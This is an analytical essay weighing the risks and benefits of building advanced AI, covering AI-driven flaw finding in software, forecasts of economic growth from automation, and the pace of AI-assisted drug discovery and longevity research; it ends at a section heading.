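Computer security has few physical steps to slow an attacker down, so it is a better place to look for harms that outpace benefits. AI has become very good at finding flaws in software, which helps both the companies that repair them and the criminals who exploit them. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 and 1,093 in November, according to Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*. A year earlier it was fixing about 100 a month. Microsoft credits AI for much of the increase. When it released each month's fixes, it knew of attackers exploiting only one of that month's flaws.

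Figures for the whole industry also suggest that repair has sped up more than attack. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports an analysis by the security company Cisco, which found that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used rose 37%. Cisco's researchers expect the surge in new flaws to level off once AI has worked through the world's stock of old code, which would be a lasting gain for defenders.

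But attacks are increasing too. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that Google's security researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about two-thirds more per month. The researchers found that attackers are getting better at using AI to work out what flaw a new fix repairs and attack organisations that haven't installed it yet. Publishing a fix therefore also helps attackers until everyone has installed it. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, reports that security experts worry about the strain such large batches of fixes put on companies' security teams.

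This fits Jones's argument well. AI can find and repair flaws quickly, but people still have to install the repairs, and an attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw. The figures count flaws rather than damage, and a single flaw can affect one company or thousands, so they do not show that harms are growing faster than benefits. So far, there is some evidence from software, but little from biology, that slow human steps hold back the benefits more than the harms.

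### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject both utopian and dystopian forecasts. They predict that AI's largest effects on the economy and society will take decades, and they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant. They expect AI's harms to resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality.

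If this were only a claim that q is low, q would cancel out, and whether to build would remain an open question, though a less important one. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that people need not worry so much about how fast developers improve AI, because both its benefits and its risks arise when people use it, which gives society many later chances to influence them.

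Most of their case, though, rests on separate reasons for the benefits and the risks. They expect slow benefits because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. They expect manageable risks because they think people can keep control of AI even if its goals are not fully aligned with human goals. The guide acknowledges that a reader can accept one argument and reject the other. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the journalist Derek Thompson agrees that the economic effects will be slow but thinks AI is unusually dangerous, especially in computer security and biology. This combination lowers p but not x, which favours caution.

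For someone who accepts both arguments, whether building is the better choice depends on how much each one changes the probabilities. Suppose a person starts with a 30% risk of catastrophe and a certain gain of 20 years. Building is then narrowly the better choice, because the risk is below the 33% threshold. If doubts about adoption cut p to 50%, the arguments about control would have to bring the risk below 20% for building to be the better choice again.

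In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, disputes both the argument that advanced AI will spread slowly and the argument that people can keep the risk low through control alone. If the group is right, slow adoption is a poor reason to discount the benefits, and control is a poor reason to discount the danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor's recent work gives more attention to the possibility of AI improving itself by automating AI research. In their guide, they wrote that the field was nowhere close to this. In his July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework but said it holds unless something like self-improvement causes a sudden break with the past. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving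 quickly while slow human and organisational change continues to limit its effects on society.

This combination is less neutral about speed than it may seem. The more confident people are that AI will become powerful, the more their doubt about its benefits must come from slow institutions rather than weak AI. Doubt about institutions lowers the expected benefits without an equal reduction in the dangers, so the two do not cancel out. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform the institutions, for example by making drug testing faster. Successful reforms would raise p and strengthen the case for building.

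### What if AI falls short but still does harm?

The proof that q cancels out assumes that nothing much happens if AI fails to become powerful. But even a disappointing AI could help criminals commit fraud or shut down a hospital's computers, and investors could lose a lot of money on it. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended against cyberattacks. A disappointing AI would also do some good, by repairing software or saving people time at work.

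Let k be the net effect of a disappointing AI on the average person, measured in years of life or something equally valuable. Building is now the better choice if

q[(1 − x)(L + pG) − L] + (1 − q)k > 0

q can now change the answer because it no longer multiplies every term. The table shows the average number of years gained or lost by building AI, assuming that people have 40 years left and that a powerful AI that avoids catastrophe is certain to add 20 more.

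| Chance that AI becomes powerful (q) | 20% catastrophe risk; disappointing AI has no effect | 20% catastrophe risk; disappointing AI costs 1 year | 40% catastrophe risk; disappointing AI adds 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +8 | +8 | −4 |
| 50% | +4 | +3.5 | −1.5 |
| 10% | +0.8 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| 1% | +0.08 | −0.91 | +0.95 |

If a disappointing AI has no effect, building is the better choice at every value of q. If it shortens people's lives by a year, building is a mistake when q is below 11%. If it lengthens them by a year and the risk of catastrophe is 40%, building is worthwhile only when q is below 20%. Scepticism about AI's power can therefore count for or against building it, depending on whether a disappointing AI would do more good than harm.

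A loss of one year is a lot for fraud and cyberattacks to cause. Jones values a year of life at $250,000, so the damage would have to reach that amount for every person. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, damage of $2,500 each, or a hundredth of a year, would reverse the decision to build only if the chance of powerful AI were below about one in 800. Ordinary harms matter more when the expected benefit of powerful AI is close to zero. With a 33% risk of catastrophe, powerful AI adds only 0.2 years on average, and the same $2,500 loss would make building a mistake if the chance of powerful AI were below about 5%.

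Only the harms that further frontier development would add belong in k. Criminals can already use existing models, and would still have them if developers stopped building stronger ones. Benefits should be counted the same way, because companies could keep using today's AI to repair their software.

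## How much economic growth can be expected?

Jones's models of acceptable risk assume that AI raises growth to 10% a year, but income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) points out that electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived during that time without changing the rate for long. He suggests that new ideas become harder to find, so an economy may need one great invention after another to keep growing at 2%. AI could be the next invention that keeps growth at that rate. People who expect much faster growth think AI is different because it could replace inventors as well as workers.

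### The case for explosive growth

The argument for rapid growth starts with the limited supply of labour. A company that keeps buying machines eventually runs out of people to operate them, so each new machine adds less output than the one before. If AI can do the work, the company can add labour by buying more computers and robots. Suppose $100 million of this equipment can produce $50 million of goods a year without human help, after subtracting the cost of repairs. Owners who reinvest half of that can expand by 25% a year for as long as they can find enough energy and raw materials.

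AI could also do research. Jones explains that long-run growth comes from ideas, because any number of people can use the same idea at once. A million workers need a million computers but only one computer design. The supply of ideas depends on how many people are looking for them. That number grows slowly, but billions of AI researchers would remove this limit.

The last step is a feedback loop. Higher output pays for more computers and research, which lead to better AI, which raises output again. If the economy doubles in 20 years, then in 10, then in 5, and so on, it doubles infinitely many times within 40 years. Economists call this a singularity. No real economy can become infinite, so the result means only that growth keeps speeding up until something outside the model stops it.

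*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of this kind. In these models, automating production usually raises growth, and automating research raises it further if the feedback loop is strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. That economy reaches a singularity within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a 50% chance that better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating, and an 80% chance that producing more chips alone could. These are guesses about AI progress, which may be much faster than economic growth.

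Barnett argues that AI able to replace human workers would raise growth rates at least tenfold, and compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880. If incomes grew 20% a year instead of 2%, they would double about every four years.

*GATE* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, presents the most detailed model of the loop. Investment buys computing power, computing power determines which tasks AI can do, and part of the extra output goes back into computing. According to the sceptical podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the model's default scenario had the world economy growing by 23% in 2027. That year is now weeks away, and no large economy is growing at close to that rate. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a more cautious version, which allows for investors who are unsure how far automation will go and workers who cannot move to new jobs. In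 that version, world growth still reaches 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks.

Epoch AI calls its model's early results preliminary. The model assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate every task, so it cannot be used to test whether that will happen. But it leaves out AI's contribution to research in fields other than AI, which could make its growth rates too low.

### Why infinite software would add only 2%

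*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calculates how much weak links would limit growth even if AI became extraordinarily good at other tasks. A car maker with unlimited free tyres can't sell many more cars, because every car still needs an engine.

How far one task can make up for another depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like tyres and engines. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one task can make up for a shortage of the others. Suppose AI can do, without limit, the tasks that now make up a share s of GDP. If nothing else changes, GDP is multiplied by

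[1 / (1 − s)]^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so infinite software would multiply GDP by 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02, making Americans only about 2% richer.

This example counts only work that software already does, but AI can also take over work that people do now. Jones and Tonetti therefore also consider unlimited automation of all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer. They put this work at a third of GDP. The table shows how many times larger GDP would become in each case.

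| What AI can do without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Everything except 5% of GDP | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Expected growth depends heavily on σ, which is hard to measure. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in the January 2026 version of their paper and 0.3 in the March version. That change alone cuts the gain from automating all cognitive work from 50% to less than 20%.

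The history of computers suggests that σ, the elasticity of substitution, is below 1. Jones notes that the share of US GDP spent on computers fell from about 3% to 2% over 25 years, even as computers spread everywhere. If computing could easily replace other things, people would have bought so much more of it as its price fell that its share would have risen.

Even the smaller gain would be large by historical standards. If AI took over all cognitive work within ten years and raised GDP by 19%, it would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, almost doubling the usual rate. A 50% gain over the same period would add about 4 points.

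### Where the 75-year delay comes from

Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens as automation spreads through both production and research. Automation produces ideas, and ideas produce more automation, so growth accelerates. The tasks that still need people determine how quickly it accelerates.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950, machines in US businesses have improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. In one simulation where this pattern continues, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed at 2%.

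Growth after that depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If they can, growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. If the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero, growth climbs very slowly towards 19% a year. But for the first 75 years, all three paths look the same. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk by the two economists, Balsinde (2026) describes the result as explosive growth "with a 75-year delay".

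A second simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their lead over people has grown by 9.5 points a year. In this simulation, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides from May 2026, Jones raises the 2040 growth figure to 13%.

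The 75-year delay therefore depends on both weak links and the assumption that AI will improve no faster than earlier machines did. If AI improves faster, growth explodes within 40 years even with the same weak links.

The faster simulation starts in 2020 with growth already above 4%, which did not happen. An economy that joined this path in 2030 would approach 10% growth in about 2050.

Both simulations also rely on a rough estimate. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic". If tasks moved to machines at only half the rate ChatGPT estimated, the estimated yearly lead of machines over people in US business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

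### Could AI remove the weak links quickly?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that new ideas in the model improve tasks across the whole economy, whereas real companies would direct research at whatever was holding them back. The model also treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so it leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up AI research in particular. Changing either assumption would make growth accelerate sooner.

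*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, largely accepts Jones and Tonetti's model but disagrees about the dates. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that may need people for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. The post predicts that by about 2030, AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires, because robots will be able to do general physical work. It expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The remaining weak links would be things like energy supply rather than human labour. The post adds that the model's historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

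If machines could do nearly everything by 2030, growth would probably be much faster than in either simulation. The argument is weakest on robots, because the post relies mainly on AI's rapid progress at computer tasks and expects physical work to follow the same pattern. Jones's example of self-driving cars suggests that progress in physical work will be slower. Self-driving cars completed a US government desert race in 2005, but more than 20 years later most cars still have human drivers.

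The post also accepts that people may go on caring for patients with dementia, but says growth does not require this work. That is true of growth in factories and data centres, but GDP weights each product by how much people spend on it. If manufactured goods become almost free, people will spend most of their money on whatever is still scarce, which could include human care. GDP would then grow only about as fast as those services, even if factories doubled their output every year.

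### What the economy shows so far

AI has had a visible effect on investment. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts US spending on AI data centres and their equipment at 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7%. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). But he said the economy would still have grown without the AI boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower.

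In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November 2026, Furman estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. Most of the money goes on imports, which do not add to US GDP. Construction is also a cost of AI, so although it raises GDP immediately, it makes people better off only if they later get something useful from the data centres.

Those benefits should appear as higher productivity, the amount workers produce per hour. Furman calls the signs of this "debatable and not large". The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimates that US productivity grew by about 1.9% in 2025, slightly below the long-run average. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more optimistic and thinks productivity growth doubled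 that year. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* starts from a growth rate of about 2.5%, but finds that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for how heavily firms were using their capacity.

Brynjolfsson's optimism draws on the productivity J-curve, which *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises. Companies that adopt a major technology first spend a lot of time training staff and reorganising work. Official statistics count those hours as an input but mostly miss the value of what the company has learned, so productivity can seem to fall before it rises. The benefits of electricity also took decades to appear. Rinehart (2026) testified to the US Senate that factories built around electric motors spread only after a long delay. The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI because of weak early figures,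 but a technology that never raised productivity would produce much the same figures at first.

Large gains in one occupation can also be hard to see in national figures. Jones mentions claims that AI has made programmers 25% more productive. If software is 2% of GDP and the whole industry produced 25% more, GDP would rise by about 0.5% at most. Spread over three years, that would be less than 0.2 percentage points a year, which is smaller than the disagreement about productivity growth in 2025.

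### What economists expect

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), he lowered this to less than 0.53% because he expected AI to struggle with tasks that depend on context and have no clear measure of success. Also in 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied that better data implied a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. AI has improved greatly since then. According to Jones's slides, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, did better than any human on Anthropic's two-hour coding exam. Acemoglu's figure is therefore a poor guide to what AI can add now, though his point about hard-to-measure tasks may still hold.

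The Kent Clark Center's *AI and Growth* reports a late-2025 poll of leading economists on whether AI would substantially raise growth in income per person over the next ten years. Weighted by confidence, the US panel's answers were 46% agree, 47% uncertain and 8% disagree. European economists gave almost the same answers. Acemoglu disagreed, saying that applications able to raise productivity substantially did not exist yet. Olivier Blanchard agreed, and thought AI would probably add at least half a percentage point a year to productivity growth.

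Most economists would consider an extra half a percentage point of growth substantial, but most AI developers would be very disappointed by it. In Epoch AI's podcast discussion *AI in 2040*, one speaker predicts that economists will find a forecast of 10% growth by 2035 insanely high and that people in AI will find it insanely low.

### How AI can advance quickly while the economy does not

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 forecasts much earlier dates. It predicts that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

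These forecasts are compatible with Furman's figures because the forecasts describe what AI will be able to do, while GDP depends on what people and companies use it for. A faster AI laboratory mostly produces better AI, which adds little to GDP until other companies use it. Even then, tasks that remain slow can limit those companies' output.

AI's contribution to GDP could grow very quickly and still stay small for years. Suppose AI adds 0.1% to GDP now and its contribution doubles every year. It would add 0.8% after three years and about 26% after eight. Small gains today are therefore only weak evidence against large gains in the 2030s. They aren't evidence for large gains either, because a contribution that stops growing at 1% would look the same for the first three years.

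If the AI Futures Project is right, Jones and Tonetti's calculation for cognitive work becomes more useful than their simulation of the historical pattern. AI would soon be able to do nearly everything a person can do on a computer, and growth would depend on how quickly companies adopted it and robots took over physical work. AI could help design the robots, but factories would still have to build them.

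### Which growth rates are plausible?

US income per person seems most likely to grow by 2–3% a year until about 2030. Productivity has not clearly risen above its long-run trend, and the gains that Blanchard, Aghion and Bunel expect would add 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

The range for the 2030s is much wider. If companies adopt AI as slowly as they adopted electricity, growth could stay at 2–3%. If AI takes over most cognitive work but robots lag behind, the weak-link formula suggests growth of about 4–6%. Growth of 10% or more probably also requires robots that can do most physical work. This could happen by the late 2030s if the forecasts of the fastest AI progress are right, but it is not the most likely outcome on present evidence. Growth of 20–30% before 2040 would require machines to take over almost every weak link within about a decade. Current data cannot rule this out, but the support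 for it comes from models and forecasts rather than economic measurements.

Jones and Tonetti's simulations range from less than 3% annual growth to explosive growth after 2040, so we can't have much confidence in any single figure. But Jones's second model of acceptable risk assumes 10% growth from the first year. Even someone who expects growth to reach 10% eventually should accept less risk for the sake of growth than that model's 4.9% threshold, because the extra income would take years to arrive.

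## How soon could AI lengthen lives?

In Jones's second model, halving the death rate justifies far more risk than even infinite consumption does. Much of the case for speed therefore depends on how soon AI could improve medicine. A new drug must go through many steps before it lengthens anyone's life. Researchers work out what causes a disease and choose a target, usually a protein that a drug could block. They design a molecule that acts on the target, test it in animals, and then test it in people, normally in three phases. If a regulator approves the drug, companies still have to make it, and doctors have to give it to enough people to lower death rates.

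The table gives typical figures for each step. The figures for the three phases come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The time needed to find a drug comes from the review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*.

| Step | Typical time | Share that pass | Has AI made it faster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the disease | Years to decades | Unknown | In part, for example by predicting the shapes of proteins |
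| Choosing a target and designing a drug | 4–5 years | Unknown | Yes, in some projects |
| Animal tests | Weeks to months per study | Varies | Little evidence |
| Phase 1: is it safe? (20–100 people) | Several months | 70% | Little evidence |
| Phase 2: does it seem to work? (up to several hundred patients) | Several months to 2 years | 33% | Little evidence |
| Phase 3: does it work better than the alternative? (300–3,000 patients) | 1–4 years | 25–30% | Little evidence |
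| FDA review | 6–10 months | Over 80% | Little evidence |
| Manufacture and wide use | Years | Varies | Little evidence |

By the FDA's figures, only about 6% of drugs that enter human trials pass all three phases. Industry analyses usually put the Phase 3 success rate closer to 60%, which would raise the overall rate to about 14%.

ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024) puts the average time from the start of Phase 1 to approval at 10.5 years. The trials and the review themselves rarely take more than about eight years. The remaining time goes to planning, raising money, finding hospitals and patients, and analysing results.

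Even approval does not prove that a drug lengthens lives. The FDA approved the first statin in 1987 because it lowered cholesterol. Convincing proof that a statin prevents deaths came only in 1994, from a Scandinavian trial that followed 4,444 heart patients for about five years.

### The most advanced AI drugs

No drug discovered by AI had full FDA approval when AIAIAI.FYI last checked, in November 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis that Japan's Takeda is developing. Stein Gold, the dermatologist who led one of its Phase 3 trials, reports in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026) that 36.5% of patients taking it had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% of those taking a rival pill. Takeda's application rests on Phase 3 results from nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments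 Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). The FDA should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. The rival pill blocks the same protein, so researchers already knew that blocking it helps patients. Zasocitinib is good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule for a known target, but it is no evidence that AI can work out what causes a disease.

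Rentosertib is a better test of that. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target and to design the molecule, which treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* puts the time from choosing the target to refining the molecule at about 18 months, but nobody ran a conventional project on the same problem for comparison.

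*Redefining drug discovery* describes a Phase 2a trial in which Insilico tested rentosertib in 71 patients at 21 Chinese sites. The researchers mainly wanted to check safety over 12 weeks, but they also measured how much air patients could breathe out. This rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the highest-dose group and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group, according to a Taiwanese news report (林, 2026, *AI製藥比傳統方法有效嗎？*). The result is promising, but each of the four groups had only about 18 people.

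In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, five years after the drug entered Phase 1. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) puts the planned size at 320 patients. Admilparant, a rival drug for the same disease, needed a 52-week trial of about 1,255 adults. Johnson's *ALOFT-IPF* (2026) reports that the lower dose slowed the loss of lung capacity but the result for the higher dose was not statistically significant. If a trial that large can produce such a puzzling result, results from a group of 18 people can easily be misleading.

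Isomorphic Labs has not yet reported any results in patients. In February 2026 it announced that its design system was more than twice as accurate on a difficult test as AlphaFold 3, an AI that predicts the structure of proteins and the molecules attached to them. When it raised $5 billion in November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported good preclinical results and said its first drugs were still on their way to clinical trials.

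Other AI drugs have failed. Verge Genomics' treatment for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). The biotech company Recursion reported that its drug REC-994 had limited efficacy, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. Most ordinary drugs fail too, so a few failures are not evidence that AI designs drugs poorly.

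### Do AI drugs succeed more often?

In the best-known comparison, published in 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI drugs (88%) passed Phase 1, compared with 40–65% for the industry in the past. Only four of ten passed Phase 2, which is close to the usual rate. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests that AI drugs do well in Phase 1 because it mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, and AI seems to be good at designing such molecules. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on whether researchers have understood the disease.

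The Phase 1 result is unlikely to be luck. If each AI drug had a 65% chance of passing, at least 21 of 24 would pass only about 1% of the time. But the companies may have chosen easier problems. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues object that most AI projects use well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and supplied much of the data themselves.

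The Phase 2 result is too uncertain to favour either side. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* compares AI drugs' 40% success rate with a current industry average of 29%. But if each AI drug had only a 29% chance of passing, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at least four out of ten would pass.

A newer comparison by the health-data company IQVIA (2026) also found that AI drugs do about as well as others in Phase 2. IQVIA considers this encouraging, because if companies were using AI to rush weak drugs into trials, more of those drugs would fail in Phase 2. Too few AI drugs had completed Phase 3 to compare. However, *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that a paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* calls AI's effect on clinical results "disappointingly limited".

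All these figures describe the AI of several years ago. A drug that finished Phase 2 in 2025 probably came from software written before 2022, and AI has improved greatly since then. The figures are a good reason to doubt claims that AI has already transformed medicine, but they are weak evidence about what current or future systems could do.

### What if discovery took no time?

Suppose finding a drug and testing it in animals takes 4.5 years, and trials and approval take another 10.5. The table shows how the total changes if either part becomes faster.

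| | Discovery | Trials and approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical drug today | 4.5 years | 10.5 years | 15 years |
| Discovery takes 18 months | 1.5 years | 10.5 years | 12 years |
| Discovery is instant | 0 | 10.5 years | 10.5 years |
| Only trials and approval are halved | 4.5 years | 5.25 years | 9.75 years |
| Discovery is instant, and trials and approval are halved | 0 | 5.25 years | 5.25 years |

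Making discovery instant shortens the total time by only 30%. Halving the time for trials and approval saves more, even if discovery takes as long as it does now. Doing both cuts the total by 65%.

AI could also increase the number of drugs without making any one of them arrive much sooner. If it proposed ten times as many good candidates, companies could test them at the same time. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares trials to a toll booth in a traffic jam, where a Ferrari gets through no faster than an old Toyota. But society could pay for more trials, and it would have a strong reason to do so if the candidates were good.

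### Could better drugs have shorter trials?

Amodei anticipates this problem in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. If AI designed drugs with large effects, trials could be smaller and faster.

The statistics support him. A common rule for the number of patients needed in each group of a trial is

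n ≈ 16 × (σ/Δ)²

where Δ is the average difference the drug makes and σ is a measure of how much patients vary. If the drug's effect is a fifth of σ, each group needs about 400 patients. If the effect is four times as large, each group needs only 25. A smaller trial is cheaper, and researchers can find the patients for it much sooner.

Safety is harder to establish in a small trial. If nobody in a trial of 100 people has a particular side effect, it could still affect up to about 3% of users. With 3,000 people, the upper limit is about 0.1%. Someone dying of cancer might accept a 3% risk of a fatal side effect, but a healthy 40-year-old who wants to age more slowly probably would not. Some harms also take years to appear, however many people take the drug.

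The COVID-19 vaccines are the best example of how quickly a new medicine can reach people. Regulators authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Governments promised to buy vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work, and companies overlapped steps usually done one at a time. The vaccine also had a large effect. In the trial's main analysis, 162 people in the placebo group caught the disease, compared with eight in the vaccine group.

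But this trial was large as well as fast. It enrolled more than 43,000 people because only a few of them would catch the virus in any given month. It finished quickly because the virus was spreading widely and a vaccine starts to protect people within weeks. Researchers had also studied coronaviruses and this type of vaccine for years. A drug meant to prevent dementia over 20 years has none of these advantages.

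AI might help more by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. In an OECD publication, Szalay calculates that cutting the failure rate by a fifth at every step would halve a project's cost. On the FDA's figures, the same cut in each of the three clinical trial phases would raise a drug's chance of passing all three from about 6% to about 15%.

Better organisation could save much of the remaining time. The investor Bijan Salehizadeh told Primack and Rychlewski that he expects AI to help with medical writing and statistics, but fears it will do little to help recruit patients at hundreds of hospitals. He may be too pessimistic, since AI agents could handle much of the paperwork. Hospitals and regulators would still have to agree to work faster. Halving the average time from Phase 1 to approval therefore seems possible, but cutting it to a few months seems unrealistic for most diseases.

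### Curing diseases and slowing ageing

Most promises about medicine concern particular diseases, such as cancer. Curing these would do immense good but would lengthen the average life less than many people expect, because someone saved from cancer at 75 may die of a stroke at 80.

An adult's yearly risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age. If medicine halved a 60-year-old's risk of dying at every future age, that person would have about the same prospects as a 52-year-old has now, which is a gain of about eight years. More generally, if medicine reduces death rates at every age by a fraction f, people gain about

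8 × log₂[1/(1 − f)]

years. Cancer causes roughly one death in six worldwide. If AI prevented 95% of cancer deaths, as Amodei hopes, the formula gives a gain of about two years. Bostrom's modest case, in which people gain 20 years although they continue to age, would require an 82% cut in deaths from all causes. Even a 90% cut would add only about 27 years.

No realistic cut of this kind could produce Bostrom's 1,400 years, which would require the risk of dying to stop rising with age. Jones's second model similarly assumes that people face the same risk at every age, so halving the death rate doubles life expectancy. The high thresholds in both models therefore depend on slowing or stopping ageing rather than on curing one disease after another.

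Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan also requires slower ageing. He points out that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, so another doubling would continue the trend. This argument is weak because much of the earlier gain came from saving children and young adults from infections. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, still has the longest human life on record.

His evidence from other animals is better. Some drugs make laboratory rodents live longer, and some tortoises live well beyond a century, so animals can clearly age at very different rates. It is much less clear whether a drug could give an adult human a tortoise's rate of ageing, because the tortoise's whole body evolved over millions of years.

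### Why proof would take so long

Researchers can show in about three years that a drug extends the lives of mice, because mice rarely live longer than that. People live much longer. Suppose a drug reduces the death rate of people in their early seventies by 20%. By a standard formula, a trial needs about 630 deaths to have a good chance of detecting the effect. If 3,000 people take part and 2% of them die each year, the trial lasts more than ten years. A trial with 10,000 people might finish in three or four, but would cost far more.

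A drug that works only if people start taking it at 40 would need a much longer trial, since few people die in their forties. Nobody could confirm directly that a drug lets people live to 150 until someone taking it reached that age. A 75-year-old who started today would turn 150 in 2101.

One way to shorten trials of drugs that might slow ageing is to count illnesses as well as deaths. Researchers designed a trial called TAME to test whether the diabetes drug metformin slows ageing in 3,000 people aged 65 to 79. They planned to count heart attacks, strokes, cancers, dementia and deaths together, which would give them enough events to test the drug in about six years.

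Another solution is to measure ageing itself. An epigenetic clock uses chemical marks on a person's DNA to estimate how fast they are ageing. If such clocks were reliable, a trial could last a year or two. In the two-year CALERIE trial, about 220 healthy adults either ate normally or tried to cut their calories. Those who cut calories seemed to age 2–3% more slowly on one clock, but two others showed no significant change. Since the clocks give different results, a drug company could choose whichever one made its drug look best.

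Substitute measures can also be badly wrong. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because these often precede sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but a trial called CAST found that patients taking two of these drugs were more than twice as likely to die as those on a placebo. Researchers had to wait and count deaths to learn this, just as they did to learn that lower cholesterol was a good substitute for fewer deaths. AI could help find a better measure of ageing by analysing old blood samples from people whose later lives are already on record, which would avoid some of the wait. Researchers would still need trials to check that changing the measure also changes how long people live.

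### Does success in mathematics carry over to medicine?

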